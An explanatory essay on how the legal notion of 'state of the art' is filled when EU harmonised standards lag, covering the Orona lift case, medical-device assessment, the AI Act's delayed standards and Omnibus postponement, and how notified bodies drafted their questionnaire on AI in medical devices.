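# Who sets the state of the art when formal standards lag: medical devices, cybersecurity and AI

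## What does "state of the art" mean in product law?

Legislators use the phrase "state of the art" in safety laws to set a level of quality without fixing the technical details. It appears in European rules on medical devices, machinery, radio equipment, data protection and network security. In product law it means, roughly, what is currently and generally accepted as good practice. When practice improves, manufacturers must meet a higher level of quality, even if the wording of the law stays the same.

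Most of the detail comes from technical standards, which committees of engineers and other experts write to support the law. Sometimes the standards come late, as the European standards for artificial intelligence have. During such a standards gap, certification bodies, auditors and laboratories must still judge products, so they use informal benchmarks, which are checklists, tests or thresholds that no law or formal standard requires. How much discretion they have depends on how the system works when the standards are in place.

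### From the law to the CE marking

In EU product law, the legislator states the required result and leaves the engineering to others. For example, the EU's 1995 lifts directive required a design that keeps people from being crushed when the car reaches the very top or bottom of its shaft. According to *Commission Decision (EU) 2021/534* (2021), the directive specified free space or a refuge beyond those end positions, but it gave no dimensions. Lawyers call this kind of provision an essential requirement.

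The dimensions come from a harmonised standard, a European technical standard written at the Commission's request to support a law. The Medical Device Coordination Group's *Guidance on standardisation for medical devices* (2024), usually called MDCG 2021-5, lays out the steps for medical devices. The Commission chairs the Group, which brings together representatives of all the member states. The Commission sends its request to two private standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, whose technical committees write the draft, mostly in parallel with the international bodies ISO and IEC. Consultants working for the Commission check the draft against the law at three stages. The standard also needs an "Annex Z", a table that matches its clauses to the legal requirements they cover and shows which requirements it covers only in part or not at all.

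A finished standard has no special legal effect until the Commission cites it in the EU's Official Journal, and the Commission can refuse to cite it or cite it with restrictions. Citation creates a presumption of conformity, which means that authorities and assessors presume that a product made to the standard meets the legal requirements the standard covers. Bisconti and Galisai (2026), in *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union*, describe this as a shift in the burden of evidence. A maker who follows a cited standard can point to a method whose adequacy others have already examined, while a maker who uses another method has to defend it in detail. Citation therefore gives considerable power to a text written by private organisations. Tretow (2026), in the law journal *ZEuS*, describes a de facto force that arises only with publication, and the EU's Court of Justice held in the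 *James Elliott* case of 2016 that a cited harmonised standard forms part of EU law.

The product must then pass a conformity assessment, which the manufacturer carries out alone or with a notified body, depending on the kind of product and its risk. A notified body is an organisation, usually private, that a member state designates for this task and that the manufacturer pays. For one of its lifts, the Spanish manufacturer Orona had one notified body, Liftinstituut, examine the model and another, TÜV SÜD, carry out the final inspection. A product that passes carries the CE marking, and its manufacturer may sell it throughout the Union.

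Under the medical device regulations, the Commission may write its own technical requirements, called common specifications, where no harmonised standard exists, where existing standards are insufficient, or where a public health concern calls for them. These can be more binding than standards. The old directive on diagnostic tests, for example, generally required manufacturers to follow them and to justify any departure with a solution at least as good. The Medical Device Coordination Group wrote in July 2024 that the Commission had never used this power under the other product laws that contain it, including the newly adopted AI Act. The Commission now seems more interested in the power, though. Its *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) would amend thirteen more product directives, including the one on lifts, with regard to digitalisation and common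 specifications.

### One phrase, several levels

MDCG 2021-5 notes that "state of the art" is not a legally defined concept, and it lists six existing, non-binding formulations rather than giving its own definition. Medical device makers most often meet the one in ISO 14971, the international standard on risk management for medical devices. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum, a voluntary group of regulators from around the world, uses the same words. This formulation defines state of the art as the "developed stage of technical capability at a given time", based on the consolidated findings of science, technology and experience. A note explains that it embodies "what is currently and generally accepted as good practice in technology and medicine", which need not be the most technologically advanced solution.

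In machine learning, by contrast, a state-of-the-art model is the one with the best score so far on some test. Such a model may be far from accepted practice, which is often just what most competent firms already do.

Even within medical device law, the wording varies. Shi (2022), in *"State-of-the-art" in new EU medical device regulations*, a master's thesis at the University of Bonn, collected the variants in the two regulations: "generally acknowledged state of the art", "state of the art in medicine", "clinical state of the art" and several more. The regulations define none of them. The translations differ even more. In one place the Spanish text has "the latest medical knowledge" where the English has "state of the art". These are different requirements, because a few researchers can know something that no hospital has yet put into practice.

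German lawyers have had terms for this difference since the Federal Constitutional Court's *Kalkar Case 1* (1978). The owner of a farm within a mile of a planned fast breeder reactor had sued to have the reactor's licence revoked. The court had to decide whether the Atomic Energy Act was too vague in requiring every necessary precaution "in the light of existing scientific knowledge and technology". The judges defended the vagueness, reasoning that rigid rules would hold back both technical development and adequate safeguards. They also distinguished three levels to which a statute can refer.

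| Level | What a measure needs | What a court has to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Generally accepted rules of technology (*allgemein anerkannte Regeln der Technik*) | A record of success in practice and the acceptance of most practitioners | What the majority of practitioners think |
| State of the art (*Stand der Technik*) | An advanced stage of development and suitability for practice; general recognition is unnecessary | Whether the measure works and is available, which may mean taking sides between experts |
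| State of science and technology (*Stand von Wissenschaft und Technik*) | Support from the latest scientific knowledge | What current research shows |

Each higher level ties the law more closely to the latest technology but makes the facts harder to establish. The Federal Constitutional Court observed that accepted rules are easy to ascertain but lag behind technology, while the state of the art avoids the lag but is harder for agencies and courts to determine. A measure also moves through the levels as it ages. Schmitz's *Conceptualising the Legal Notion of 'State of the Art'* reports a life cycle from the German IT security association TeleTrust, in which a measure begins as a research result, becomes state of the art when it reaches the market, becomes a generally accepted rule as it spreads, and finally loses that status when experts stop recognising it.

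Commentators disagree about the top level. *Standardization and the state of the art*, an article from KAN, Germany's commission for occupational safety and standardisation, defines it as what is technically feasible at present. Schmitz takes it to include the latest scientific knowledge, whether or not that knowledge can yet be put into practice. Schmitz's reading fits the judgment better, since the judges derived from this level a principle of the best possible protection against dangers and risks.

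The medical definition is harder to place on this scale. "Generally accepted as good practice" sounds like the bottom level, the generally accepted rules, and the Constitutional Court said expressly that state of the art, as it uses the term, does not require general recognition. Suppose three manufacturers have begun to use, with success, a new test that catches faults the customary test misses. The test could already be state of the art on the German scale, but it probably isn't under the wording of ISO 14971, because most of the field has yet to adopt it. The official guide to the EU's machinery directive, which KAN summarises, is closer to the German view, under which solutions match the state of the art if they use the most effective technical means that are generally available on the market at a reasonable cost. These definitions depend mainly on what works and can be bought, whereas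 the medical one depends mainly on what the profession has come to accept, so it gives more weight to whoever speaks for the profession.

### Taking into account, and complying

The medical device regulations oblige manufacturers to "take into account" the generally acknowledged state of the art. The Medical Device Coordination Group insists that this differs from complying with a standard, because a device must meet the legal requirements and a standard is one way to show that it does. Using standards is voluntary, with a few exceptions such as the symbols on labels. The newest edition of a standard commonly counts as a description of the state of the art, whether or not the Commission has cited it, so a manufacturer should know that edition and be able to explain any departure from it. The manufacturer may use another standard or its own solution if it shows in the technical file, through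 a deeper risk assessment or a gap analysis, that the result satisfies the law.

The same logic ties the assessor's hands. A notified body must take harmonised standards, common specifications, guidance and best-practice documents into consideration even where the manufacturer claims to follow none of them. It may not make any one standard compulsory, "not even on the basis of 'compliance with the state of the art'", as the Group puts it. If it could, a voluntary document would turn into law at the assessor's desk, without a legislator having decided on it. (MDCG 2021-5 is itself not binding, and only the Court of Justice can settle what the regulations mean.)

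In practice, an assessor who cannot demand a standard can still keep asking why the alternative is as good until they are convinced, and the obvious comparison is with the standard. Following the standard is usually cheaper, so it can become the default even though nobody may impose it.

The cited edition of a standard may also not be the current one, because an old edition can stay in the Official Journal after the standards bodies have replaced it. In the 2017 *Global Garden Products* case, about machinery, the EU's General Court ruled that a replaced standard continued to confer the presumption until the Commission expressly withdrew the reference. A manufacturer can then have an older edition that confers the presumption and a newer one that reflects the state of the art but doesn't confer it. ZVEI's *Positionspapier zum Umgang mit hEN* (2026) says that many of the listed standards no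 longer match the state of the art, and dates the problem from *James Elliott*. The mechanism it describes is real, but ZVEI is a German industry association whose members want quicker citation, so its "many" deserves some caution.

### Half a metre of headroom

The dispute over Orona's M33v3 lift tested a manufacturer's right to depart from a standard. The harmonised standard for lifts, EN 81-1, required a metre between the roof of the car and the ceiling of the shaft. The M33v3 could leave as little as half a metre, and Orona compensated with other safeguards, chiefly a redundant brake that a notified body had certified separately as a safety component. Both of Orona's notified bodies approved the lift. The German authority ZLS banned it in November 2015. ZLS conceded that the safeguards made an accident less likely, but argued that halving the space would make an accident worse, because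 a technician on the roof would need longer to lie down than to crouch.

In March 2021, after more than five years and using two outside experts, the European Commission declared the ban unjustified. It reasoned that the space would shrink to half a metre only if the brake failed. If the brake fails in a lift built to the standard, the car shoots upwards and very probably crushes anyone on the roof despite the extra half-metre. Orona's brake made such a failure far less likely.

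Germany sued the Commission and lost in *Germany v Commission* (Case T-349/21), known as *Orona* after the manufacturer, which the General Court decided on 13 September 2023. According to the Medical Device Coordination Group, the judges confirmed that a manufacturer may choose a solution equivalent to the one in a cited harmonised standard, because accepting only identical measures would exclude every alternative, however safe, and hinder innovation. They added that harmonised standards represent the state of the art but do not settle it in every case, since that depends on how clear their contents are. ZLS's *Allgemeinverfügung zum Vollzug des Produktsicherheitsgesetzes* (2024) then withdrew the ban retroactively.

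Liftinstituut could not simply check the design against EN 81-1, so it needed other criteria. It had them in a November 2009 position paper from NB-L, the group in which the notified bodies for lifts coordinate their work. The paper set out how to judge when a smaller or differently shaped free space is as good as the standard's, and it listed further points to weigh, such as warning signs, ergonomics and the frequency of maintenance. The assessors had written it for their own use, and it was neither a law nor a harmonised standard, but the European Commission cited it when it found in Orona's favour.

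In *Kalkar*, the Federal Constitutional Court said that when the legislature uses a vague term, it leaves a "regulatory deficit" that the authorities, and if necessary the courts, fill. They did so in Orona's case, but the General Court ruled eleven years after Liftinstituut issued its first certificate in 2012, when somebody already had to decide what the term required. Officials cannot always supply the content in advance either. Germany's federal cybersecurity office, the BSI, says it is impossible to describe the state of the art in general and conclusive terms because the necessary measures differ from case to case. German law allows industry associations to propose security standards for their own sector, but Schmitz warns that outsiders may not learn which criteria they used, and that an association has an interest in winning approval for what its members already regard as best practice.

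Because the law refers to accepted practice, someone has to decide what is accepted. Where no standard does this, the first to decide are often the people who assess or make the products. Their judgments also affect what counts as accepted, because once enough assessors have approved a method, their approvals are themselves good evidence that the field accepts it.

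## How large is the gap in AI standards, and who decides in the meantime?

As of early December 2026, the EU's AI Act has one cited harmonised standard, which covers how a company organises its work but not how well its product must perform. The Act, a regulation that entered into force in August 2024, places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" AI systems. Some systems are high-risk because of their use, and Annex III lists the fields, including biometrics, hiring, education, migration and access to essential services. Others are high-risk because they are part of products, such as lifts or medical devices, that need an outside safety assessment under older EU laws.

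The company that develops such a system and puts it on the market is its "provider". The provider must ensure, among other things, sound risk management, good data, human oversight, accuracy and robustness.

### Three and a half years of drafting

The Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for the standards in May 2023, while legislators were still negotiating the Act. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the two organisations missed the first deadline of April 2025. The Commission updated its request in June 2025 and moved the deadline to August, which the two organisations also missed.

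The European Commission wants standards in ten areas: risk management, data, logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, quality management and conformity assessment. Conformity assessment is on the list, so assessors lack an agreed method as well as agreed requirements.

A European standard takes six years on average, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026), but the Commission's first deadline for the AI standards allowed only 23 months. CEN and CENELEC's joint committee on AI, JTC 21, is late by the Act's timetable but not by the usual pace of standard-setting.

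CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* describes how the two organisations' technical boards tried to speed up work on the AI standards in October 2025. A small group of experts already active in JTC 21 would finish six of the most delayed drafts. The committee's working groups would then receive each draft for information and final comments, before a public enquiry open to all national members. If the enquiry went well, the organisations would skip the usual formal vote, and JTC 21 would deal with any comments in the next version of the standard. The boards hoped to have the standards by the end of 2026.

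These measures speed up the work by reducing participation. Small firms, academics and campaign groups sit in JTC 21 alongside industry, but under the new procedure most of them respond to a text that a few people have written. The treatment of comments looks like the more serious problem. A national body might point out an error during the enquiry, and the standard might still be published with that error. If the Commission then cites that version, products made to it have the presumption of conformity until the Commission withdraws the reference.

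CEN and CENELEC answered that the enquiry remains open to everyone and that the measures are exceptional and temporary. Outside pressure for openness continues. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reports that the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, raised the issue with the Commission in November 2026.

### The one standard that exists

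The quality management standard, EN 18286, was further along than the six delayed drafts. JTC 21 sent it to public enquiry in the autumn of 2025. CEN's catalogue entry for the standard, *Artificial intelligence* (2026), lists a formal approval vote that closed on 11 June 2026, so the members apparently did vote on this one.

Sources give different publication dates for EN 18286 because they refer to different events. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced the published standard on 30 July. The standard did not yet confer a presumption of conformity, because the Commission had not cited it. The Commission did so on 14 October through Implementing Decision 2026/2274, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026). Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026)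 adds that the Commission announced the citation on 19 October. The October publication that the European Parliament's researchers mention therefore appears to be the citation.

The exact scope of the presumption of conformity is slightly unclear. In its June 2025 request, the European Commission described it as covering Articles 9 to 15 of the Act, but the duty to run a quality management system is in Article 17. Legislators seem to assume a wider scope, since their 2026 amendments also refer to a presumption of conformity with providers' obligations, which include the duty in Article 17.

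EN 18286, which CEN-CENELEC said "changes everything", gives companies a clearer way to show that they have proper procedures for design, testing, documentation and monitoring after sale. But the October 2025 draft explains quality as compliance with all the requirements that the Act places on providers, so the standard relies on other documents to settle what those requirements mean. One of them, on risk management, was still a working draft at the time. A firm that sells hiring software could follow EN 18286 fully, with test plans, records and named managers, and still not know whether its software is allowed to overlook one in five suitable applicants.

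### The postponement

Under the Act's original timetable, most high-risk duties would have applied from 2 August 2026, whether or not standards were ready. Six days before that date, an amending law took effect, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI. It is dated 8 July 2026 and was published in the Official Journal on 24 July. (The European Parliament's timeline gives 29 May, which cannot be right, since the Council of the EU (2026) places Parliament's vote on 16 June and the Council's own decision on 29 June.) In the regulation's second recital, legislators blame a compliance burden "heavier than expected" on the late standards and the late establishment of national governance and conformity assessment.

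*Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the Spanish law firm Cuatrecasas, gives the new start dates. Duties for the uses in Annex III begin on 2 December 2027, sixteen months later than planned, and duties for AI in regulated products on 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. These dates are fixed, so the duties will begin even if the standards are still missing.

The postponement covers only high-risk systems, so some rules already apply without formal standards. Rules for general-purpose AI models, the kind that underlie chatbots, have applied since August 2025. As of October 2026, the Commission had not even requested standards for these models. It refers companies to a voluntary Code of Practice, which cannot give them a presumption of conformity.

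The newest example is a ban that began to apply on 2 December 2026. It covers AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent, as well as general image generators that can foreseeably produce such material and lack "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. Under Recital 12 of the amending law, safeguards are adequate if they match state-of-the-art measures and demonstrably prevent such output or sufficiently reduce its likelihood. The recital lists examples, including cleaned training data, filters and training the model to refuse, but sets no maximum acceptable failure rate. None of the ten requested standards covers this ban, so the provider has to judge what is sufficient, and an authority may later disagree.

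### Who judges each kind of system

Article 43 of the Act determines who assesses a high-risk system before sale. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which reproduces the official amendments, shows that legislators rewrote only the article's third paragraph, which covers regulated products. The article's rules for Annex III systems have not changed since 2024.

| Type of system | Who judges it before sale | Start of the duties |
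|---|---|---|
| Annex III uses other than biometrics | The provider | 2 December 2027 |
| Biometric systems | A notified body, unless the provider has fully applied harmonised standards or common specifications | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products | Whoever assesses the product under its own sector's law, often a notified body | 2 August 2028 |
| General-purpose AI models | The provider, under the supervision of the Commission's AI Office | 2 August 2025 |

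For most Annex III systems, nobody outside the company checks the product before it goes on sale. The provider examines its own system, writes the technical file and signs the declaration. This would be true even with a full set of standards, but without them the provider also writes the criteria it checks the product against. National market surveillance authorities can inspect the system afterwards, but they will have no standard to compare it with either.

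Under Article 43(1), the provider of a biometric system, such as face recognition, may assess its own system only if it has applied harmonised standards, or common specifications, that cover the requirements. If these don't exist, or if it has applied only some of them, it must go to a notified body. A public market surveillance authority takes the notified body's place if police, immigration or asylum authorities are to use the system. Since no cited standard yet covers accuracy, robustness or data, a provider facing the duties today would need this outside assessment. The lack of standards therefore gives notified bodies more work and more discretion in biometrics, and these bodies will lose some of both once the standards arrive.

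Under a new procedure, the AI Office will in most cases be responsible for assessing a biometric system if a company builds it on its own general-purpose model or if it is part of a very large online platform. The Commission must delegate the work to a notified body, which acts on its behalf. The provider pays the body directly, but the wording suggests that the Commission picks it. If so, the provider cannot seek out a lenient one.

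A sector's existing assessors will also assess the AI in its regulated products. For example, a notified body for medical devices will examine the AI requirements as part of its ordinary device assessment. It may do so before it is designated under the AI Act, provided that the authorities have checked its independence and AI competence as part of its existing notification. It must apply for designation under the Act by 28 January 2028, about six months before the duties begin.

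The amended paragraph is unclear for manufacturers whose sector's law lets them avoid a notified body by following harmonised standards. One sentence lets them keep that option only if they have also applied standards or common specifications covering all the AI requirements. Under a later sentence, manufacturers need not choose an outside assessment merely because a product contains high-risk AI. While the AI standards are missing, the first sentence appears to rule out self-assessment, but the later one appears to allow it. Someone will probably have to ask the Commission or a court which sentence prevails.

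The Commission may also limit some of the AI Act's requirements for regulated products where the sector's own law already protects people at least as well. It must specify where this is the case by 2 August 2027.

No figure is readily available for how many notified bodies member states have designated under the AI Act. The relevant rules have applied since August 2025, but legislators were still complaining of delays in July 2026, so the number is probably small. If it stays small, a few organisations will have a large say in what biometric providers must prove, at least at first.

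### What "appropriate" accuracy leaves open

Article 15 of the Act requires a high-risk system to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity". The provider must test the system against metrics and thresholds it defined beforehand, and must state the system's accuracy in the instructions for use. Article 8 adds that providers should take into account the generally acknowledged state of the art, a phrase also used in the medical device regulations. None of these provisions sets a numerical threshold, and the Omnibus did not change them.

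Suppose a company sells software that screens job applications, which is an Annex III use. It tests the software on 10,000 applications, of which 500 come from suitable people. The software scores each applicant, and the company must choose the passing score. The figures below are invented, but the arithmetic is typical of any task where the cases of interest are rare.

| | Low cut-off | High cut-off | Rejecting everyone |
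|---|---|---|---|
| Suitable applicants who pass (of 500) | 400 | 300 | 0 |
| Unsuitable applicants who pass (of 9,500) | 950 | 190 | 0 |
| Accuracy: correct decisions out of all decisions | 89.5% | 96.1% | 95.0% |
| Recall: suitable applicants who pass | 80% | 60% | 0% |
| Precision: suitable people among those who pass | 30% | 61% | undefined |

If the company measures accuracy, the high cut-off scores higher than the low one, and so does a program that rejects every applicant. If it measures recall, which matters most to a suitable person who needs a job, the low cut-off is clearly better. An employer who wants a short list may care more about precision and prefer the high cut-off. All of these metrics are reasonable, and the word "appropriate" does not specify which one to use.

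After picking a metric, the company needs a threshold for acceptable performance. With the low cut-off, the software rejects 100 suitable people out of 500. Whether that is acceptable depends on the alternative. A tired recruiter with 10,000 applications might miss more, but nobody has told the company whether to compare its product with a recruiter, rival software or some absolute minimum.

The test data can affect the result as much as the software does. Suppose that 100 of the 500 suitable applicants have foreign degrees, and that the low cut-off lets through 40 of them, against 360 of the other 400. Recall is then 40% for applicants with foreign degrees and 90% for the rest, but the overall figure of 80% does not show this difference. If only 10 of the 500 suitable applicants in the test set had foreign degrees, the same software would have an overall recall of 89%. The Act requires representative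 data, but somebody must still decide which population the data should represent and which groups to report separately.

To test robustness, the company could reword or reformat each application without changing its substance and count how often the verdict changes. If 3% of the verdicts change, 300 people's outcomes depended on layout or phrasing. Different alterations would give a different percentage, and again no text sets the limit.

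The company that sells hiring software makes all these choices itself. A notified body would review them for face recognition, and the device's assessor would review them for AI in a medical device. Each would naturally look at what others in the field report. If most vendors publish a single overall accuracy figure, a vendor who does the same can argue that it follows accepted practice, even though that figure doesn't show which people the software serves worst.

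A finished standard would help, though perhaps less than companies hope. It could require providers to report results separately for different groups and to justify their thresholds, and it could define a set of alterations for robustness tests. But it could hardly set one minimum recall for hiring, face recognition and tumour detection. How many suitable applicants a program may wrongly reject is also partly a political question. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, concluded that neither the Act nor the technical standards are likely to resolve the hard legal and political questions that the requirements raise. If it is right, part of the gap will remain after the standards are finished.

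### Is the delay a good thing?

The case for postponement rests mainly on the cost of proving compliance without a standard. Every provider would have to invent and defend its own method, and small firms would find this hardest. Kilian, Jäck and Ebel (2025), in *European AI Standards*, call harmonised standards the cornerstone of efficient compliance. They interviewed 23 European organisations that develop AI applications, including the model developer Mistral and the defence company Helsing, about how they were dealing with standards that existed only in draft. More time could also improve the standards, since a less rushed committee has less reason to skip votes and put off comments.

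The case against is that companies cannot wait for the standards to be finished. A company that must comply in December 2027 has to design its product and plan its tests well before then. It may use draft standards or ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 international standard for managing AI. The European Commission has warned that the goals and definitions of ISO/IEC 42001 do not match the quality management system that the Act requires, which is why the Commission asked for a new standard. By the time the European standards arrive, companies will have paid for other methods and assessors will be used to them, so both will have good reason to want the official text to resemble what they already do. Meanwhile, people assessed using high-risk systems must wait longer for the Act's protection.

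The delay still seems better than starting the duties on 2 August 2026, when no AI standard had been cited. Providers would then have relied on informal benchmarks for binding declarations of conformity. Now they have time to correct a poor choice of benchmark before it has legal consequences.

This advantage depends on the standards arriving in time. As of October 2026, only EN 18286 was finished, and it took about a year to go from public enquiry to citation. At that pace, a draft that entered its enquiry today would be cited just as the Annex III duties begin, leaving companies no time to adapt their products. The Commission could write common specifications instead, and the amended Act also requires it to request standards that would let manufacturers comply with both the AI Act and their own sector's law, but these will take time too.

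The postponement holds back informal practice less in regulated products. Medical devices that contain AI already need approval under the medical device regulations, whatever the date in the AI Act, and notified bodies have written their own questionnaire for assessing them.

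## How did notified bodies write the checklist for AI in medical devices?

Software that suggests a diagnosis or treatment usually counts as a medical device in the EU. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2023), it regularly falls into a risk class where the manufacturer needs a notified body. Companies were building machine learning into such software before the Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, so notified bodies had to decide early on what to ask manufacturers about it.

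Notified bodies had few official texts to work from. By mid-2025, four years after the Medical Device Regulation began to apply, the Commission had cited only about 20 harmonised standards under it and adopted almost no common specifications. The few common specifications that exist cover subjects such as the reprocessing of single-use devices and products like coloured contact lenses, and none covers AI.

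Even a cited standard may cover very little. Sudmann (2024), in the Vienna conference talk *Wenn MDR auf KI trifft*, gives the example of the standard on label symbols. Annex Z lists the standard as partly covering the requirement that a device be safe in combination with other equipment, but the standard does so only because a symbol can point the user to safety information in the instructions.

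Sudmann, an auditor at the notified body mdc, reviewed the standards that a maker of medical AI might use. Ten standards and technical reports on medical software, covering topics such as risk management and usability, contained nothing on AI. There were also more than thirty international documents on AI, which Sudmann accepted as the state of the art but judged unsuitable for proving that a device complies with the law.

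The main obstacle is that the Medical Device Regulation and the AI standards define "risk" differently. In the regulation, it means the probability of harm combined with its severity. The AI standards use a definition from general business management, the effect of uncertainty on objectives, which includes good effects. A company could properly manage risks under the AI standards' definition, including the risk of a late product launch, without estimating how many patients a wrong diagnosis might injure. After explaining this, Sudmann referred the audience to a questionnaire that the German notified bodies had written themselves.

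### Seven authors and no standard

The questionnaire developed from a private project. The Johner Institute, a German consultancy for medical device makers, had been following the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which had begun to discuss software that keeps learning after sale. According to the Institute, the FDA had still not explained how to evaluate even a "frozen" algorithm, one that stays the same after release. The Institute announced that it was developing its own guideline "together with a notified body".

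The result was Johner and Molnar's *Guideline for Manufacturers of Medical Devices using Machine Learning*, dated 22 November 2019. It has seven authors. Christian Johner represented the consultancy, and Christoph Molnar was a researcher at LMU Munich. Andreas Purde and Abtin Rad worked for the notified body TÜV SÜD, Christian Dierks for the firm Dierks + Company, and Stefan Bunk and Sven Piechottka for the AI company Merantix. No author is listed as representing a hospital, patient group or public authority.

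The guideline says its purpose is to tell manufacturers what notified bodies expect and, as far as possible, to compensate for the missing harmonised standard "in the interim". A standard was expected to take years, and the target date for publishing the guideline was July 2019. The guideline accepts that, at this speed, the text could not be agreed with as many parties as might have been desirable. CEN and CENELEC made a similar trade-off when they sped up the AI standards in 2025, but they kept a public enquiry. The guideline mentions no such step.

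The checklist's criteria are statements that an assessor can mark as met or not met, some with tips for auditors. Most concern the manufacturer's procedures, and none sets a minimum performance for the product. The manufacturer has to derive those figures from the device's purpose. In one example, software helps radiologists find cancer on CT images of the head, and the manufacturer decides that 95% of radiologists using it must detect the cancer. From this it derives a stricter requirement for the algorithm alone, which must flag 97 of every 100 cancers (a sensitivity of 97%).

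The manufacturer then lists the corresponding figures for other methods and has to give a justification if its device is no better. So the guideline limits how low a manufacturer can aim, but the limit depends on what other methods are available. A footnote adds that the state of the art in technology can be lower than the state of science, particularly where the best known method is invasive or very expensive. This is close to the distinction that the Federal Constitutional Court drew in *Kalkar*, and the guideline uses the less demanding level.

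### From the guideline to the questionnaire

In January 2020, the guideline was up for discussion in Brasília at a meeting of a focus group on AI for health run by the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency. The group worked on good practices for more than two years. Molnar and Piechottka contributed to ITU's draft of May 2022, alongside regulators, and Johner co-edited the final text, ITU's *Good practices for health applications of machine learning* (2022), which is not binding.

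IG-NB, the alliance of German notified bodies for medical devices, published its first questionnaire on AI on 6 November 2020, less than a year after the guideline. A newer version existed by June 2022, and the University of Marburg put it on a reading list for law students. By March 2024, IG-NB had reached version 5.1. IG-NB and Team-NB, the European association of notified bodies for medical devices, adopted a common English text, *Artificial Intelligence in Medical Devices* (2024), on 14 November 2024.

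The common text has 28 pages and about 190 questions. Its version history starts with the German questionnaire of 2020. Neither the history nor the list of references mentions the guideline, but the wording leaves little doubt that the common text is connected to it.

| Subject | Guideline, 2019 | Joint questionnaire, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| General approach | Safety "can only be achieved through a process-oriented approach" | Identical wording |
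| People who label the data | The manufacturer monitors that they are "continually fit and willing to perform the labelling" | The manufacturer monitors that they are "permanently capable and willing to perform during labelling" |
| Users of the device | Usability tests show whether users "blindly trust or mistrust the results" | Usability tests show whether users "blindly trust the product or check the results" |

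Labelling means marking each training example with the right answer, such as "tumour" or "no tumour". The two versions of the labelling item read like separate translations of one German sentence. The questionnaire also calls itself "the guideline" in places.

A translation seems to have turned a check on the model's confidence into a check on danger to patients. The 2019 text called for manufacturers to examine the cases in which a model is "particularly secure and particularly insecure". A footnote explains that a model is insecure when it gives probabilities around 0.5, so the intended meaning was evidently certain and uncertain. The German word *sicher* can mean certain, secure or safe. In the 2024 text, the question is about cases where the model's decision is "particularly safe or particularly unsafe", and there is a further question about worst-case scenarios. The new question may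 well be useful, but it probably wouldn't have survived in this form if a standards committee had sent the text out for comment in several languages.

Team-NB and IG-NB cite the laws, standards or official guidance that support each question, except for fourteen where they had nothing to cite and put only a slash. Eleven of the fourteen concern labelling or the evaluation of the model. Thirteen of the fourteen have a counterpart in the 2019 guideline, and the exception is about confidence intervals. So where the notified bodies ask for something without citing an official source, they rely almost entirely on a guideline that seven people wrote.

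Two of the seven, Purde and Rad, also co-wrote the joint questionnaire, which has 33 authors. The other five (Johner, Molnar, Dierks and the two from Merantix) are not listed as authors. *Cybersecurity for Medical Devices*, a sister document by Küfner, Rad and colleagues, gives affiliations for several of the questionnaire's other authors, including staff of TÜV Rheinland, mdc, DNV Medcert, Berlin Cert and DQS Med, and a representative of the German association of TÜV companies. By 2024 the text therefore had the support of a large part of the profession and no longer depended on one notified body and its partners.

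### What the assessors changed

Besides turning statements into questions, the notified bodies added a section on attacks specific to AI, such as poisoning the training data or altering an image so that the model misreads it. They also added questions about lay users and about patients who withdraw consent to the use of their data. One addition is that manufacturers across Europe should compare their data, where appropriate, with figures from "the Federal Statistical Office". This is the German office, which shows where the text came from.

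Other items disappeared or became weaker. Under the 2019 guideline, the manufacturer had to document how it kept its development team away from the test data. The corresponding question in 2024 is only how the manufacturer ensures that nobody has used the test data for training or validation. This is weaker because a developer who can see the test cases may adjust the model to them, perhaps without noticing, even if the model never trains on them. The device then performs better in the test than it will on new patients.

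The requirements for the instructions for use changed in a similar way. In 2019 the instructions had to name the training data, describe the model and state its quality metrics. In 2024 the questions on all three points begin with "If useful", with a note that the answer may depend on the context. The 2024 text also drops the requirements to list possible ethical problems and to assess socially unacceptable outputs, such as discriminatory ones, although it has more questions about bias.

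The text became stricter in at least one respect without a new requirement. The 2019 guideline includes several techniques for explaining a model's decisions, such as working out how a patient's data would have to change for the model to reach a different result. It also includes a note that these techniques depend on the type of model and "cannot be demanded as a general best practice". The questionnaire keeps the techniques, mostly as things the manufacturer should "consider", but replaces the note with a general statement that the questions refer to best practice "from the authors' point of view".

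The assessors tightened the guideline in some areas and loosened it in others. Their questionnaire covers security and data more fully, and what users are told less fully. It still sets no minimum figures. Manufacturers must derive their quality criteria from the state of the art, "including available benchmarks", so they have to find out for themselves what others achieve.

It does settle one of the choices that the AI Act leaves open. A manufacturer has to report its metrics separately for different features of the data, where applicable, as well as overall, which would have exposed the poor result for foreign degrees in the hiring example. (The question appears twice in a row in slightly different words, which suggests that nobody had much time for editing.)

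### How a voluntary list acquired force

Team-NB and IG-NB state that their document makes no claim to "mandatory application", but two official texts make it hard for a manufacturer to ignore.

In August 2022 the Medical Device Coordination Group, a group of EU regulators, published a position paper, MDCG 2022-14, because it worried that notified bodies had too little capacity and that devices would disappear from the market. Among other measures, the Group asked notified bodies to develop common guidance to help manufacturers in the application phase. Its worry was reasonable, since 34% of device makers in a 2023 survey cited by acatech, the German academy of engineering, said they were discontinuing individual products in the EU.

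Team-NB and IG-NB present their questionnaire as a response to this request, but the German bodies had published their first version almost two years earlier. The regulators' request therefore gave official backing to a list that assessors already had. The regulators' stated aim was to make applications run more smoothly, and they did not settle how strict the questions should be.

The second text is section 4.5.1 of Annex VII to the Medical Device Regulation, which requires notified bodies to consider guidance and best-practice documents. The section does not limit who may write these documents, so notified bodies can publish their own view of best practice, which they are then legally required to consider.

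Notified bodies still cannot insist on the questionnaire, because they may not make even a standard compulsory, and the questionnaire has been through none of a standard's procedures. A manufacturer could decline to answer a question and argue that its device is safe for other reasons.

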